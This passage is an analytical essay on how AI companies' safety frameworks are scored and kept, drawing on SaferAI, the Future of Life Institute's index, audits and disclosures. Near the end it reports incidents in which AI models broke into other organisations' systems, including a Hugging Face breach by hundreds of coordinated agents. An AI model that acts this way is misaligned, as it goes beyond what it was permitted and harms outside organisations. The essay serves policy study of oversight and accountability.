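SaferAI accepts that its criteria are "an aspirational benchmark". It replies that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries, and that a company combining the best existing practices would already score 54 per cent. The objection is strong for some criteria, such as expressing a company's acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. No company scored above 10 per cent on this, and nobody has the data to do it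 well for rare disasters. But the objection is weak for criteria such as appointing an internal auditor, which doesn't require a history of accidents.

Companies also want flexibility. Anthropic has argued that rigid commitments can distort a company's judgement of risk, and the Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. SaferAI's answer is that vague wording may suit a company that is still learning how to manage risk, but not a framework that regulators and the public are meant to use to hold the company to account.

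A company with excellent private practices could also score badly because it writes little down. SaferAI concedes this but says it chose practices that companies ought to make public. It recognises that detailed promises may expose companies to legal liability, and regards that as part of being accountable. Conversely, a company with weaker practices can score well. Companies outside the top five achieved the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because it is easy to make ambitious promises about dangers that a company's models are far from posing.

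Some of the Future of Life Institute's choices are harder to defend. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could be open and still reject that call. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement among reviewers or an average of A's and F's.

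### Do companies keep their promises?

In an announcement titled *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Ben Cumming (2025) presented the institute's earlier grades as evidence that companies often don't meet their public safety commitments. But a low grade doesn't show that a company broke a promise, because the panel applies its own standards. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

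SaferAI names six companies that agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework but had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

xAI's framework contains the only detailed risk model that SaferAI found in any of the twelve, a five-step account of how someone might make a biological or chemical weapon. The company also promised to share its test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI had not broken a rule in force, since the thresholds were only a draft, but the case shows how much can depend on which version an assessor uses.

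Google DeepMind's third edition added new risks, but SaferAI found that it also became less specific. The second edition gave twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI progress, while the third referred only to "historical rates". The third edition also replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". The company's practices may not have changed, but the new wording makes it harder to tell whether it has broken a commitment.

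The same problem affects promises to pause. A company that changes its promise before the promise applies will have a clean compliance record. The 2026 index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

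Much of the remaining evidence comes from the companies themselves, including Anthropic's disclosures about its late tests in 2024 and its missing biological weapons filters. Nobody could have discovered either lapse by reading the company's policy. A company that looks for its own failures and publishes them will seem less reliable than one that does neither.

Independent audits would help to correct this. G42 promises an external audit of its compliance every year. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised one roughly every year, but only to check whether it had followed its procedures. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic wrote a required report on time without assessing whether the report's conclusion was right. METR went further in its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and examined the company's reasoning.

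None of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. This was still a problem in practice in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic could both remove confidential information from METR's reports.

Employees can also provide evidence, if they feel able to speak. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Its reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

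California's law gives companies a stronger reason to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could easily show that a company had missed a deadline, but would struggle to show that it had broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

### Does following a framework reduce harm?

SaferAI suggests that raising the typical framework to the best current standard could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. Its scores can't test that assumption. A company could earn full marks for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or promise an audit and then choose an auditor who knows little about AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise warns that the index's scores don't certify how safely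 any particular model performs in use.

Researchers can't simply compare outcomes either. None of these companies has caused a catastrophe on the scale the frameworks address, so companies with good and bad scores have the same record. There is also no good comparison group, because all the leading American developers have frameworks, and companies without one, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, differ in many other ways, including how capable their models are.

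Smaller incidents offer some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both rankings, yet each had models break into other organisations' systems in 2026. But the two companies also run some of the most capable models and have disclosed a great deal about what went wrong, so their record might look worse than that of a less careful company that has weaker models and discloses less.

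The 2026 index identified one relevant weakness weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute concluded that the risks of this period remained largely unassessed. Earlier outside tests might not have prevented the breach, which involved hundreds of agents working together, but the assessors were right to worry about risks inside a company before release.

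The effect of a single safeguard is easier to measure than the effect of a whole framework. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard set-up greatly reduced its models' tendency to attack infrastructure, but its framework had not led it to use that set-up in the tests where the breach began. To credit a framework with preventing harm, researchers would need to show both that a safeguard works and that the company would not have used it without the framework.

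Companies could make safeguards easier to judge by saying in advance how well they must work. A framework might require, for example, that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round a model's restrictions succeed. No company scored above 10 per cent on setting targets of this kind. Without a target, a test can show how often a safeguard fails but not whether it is good enough under the company's own policy.

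GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add to the risk from competitors' models. Each company could therefore follow its framework exactly while the total risk from all of them kept rising.
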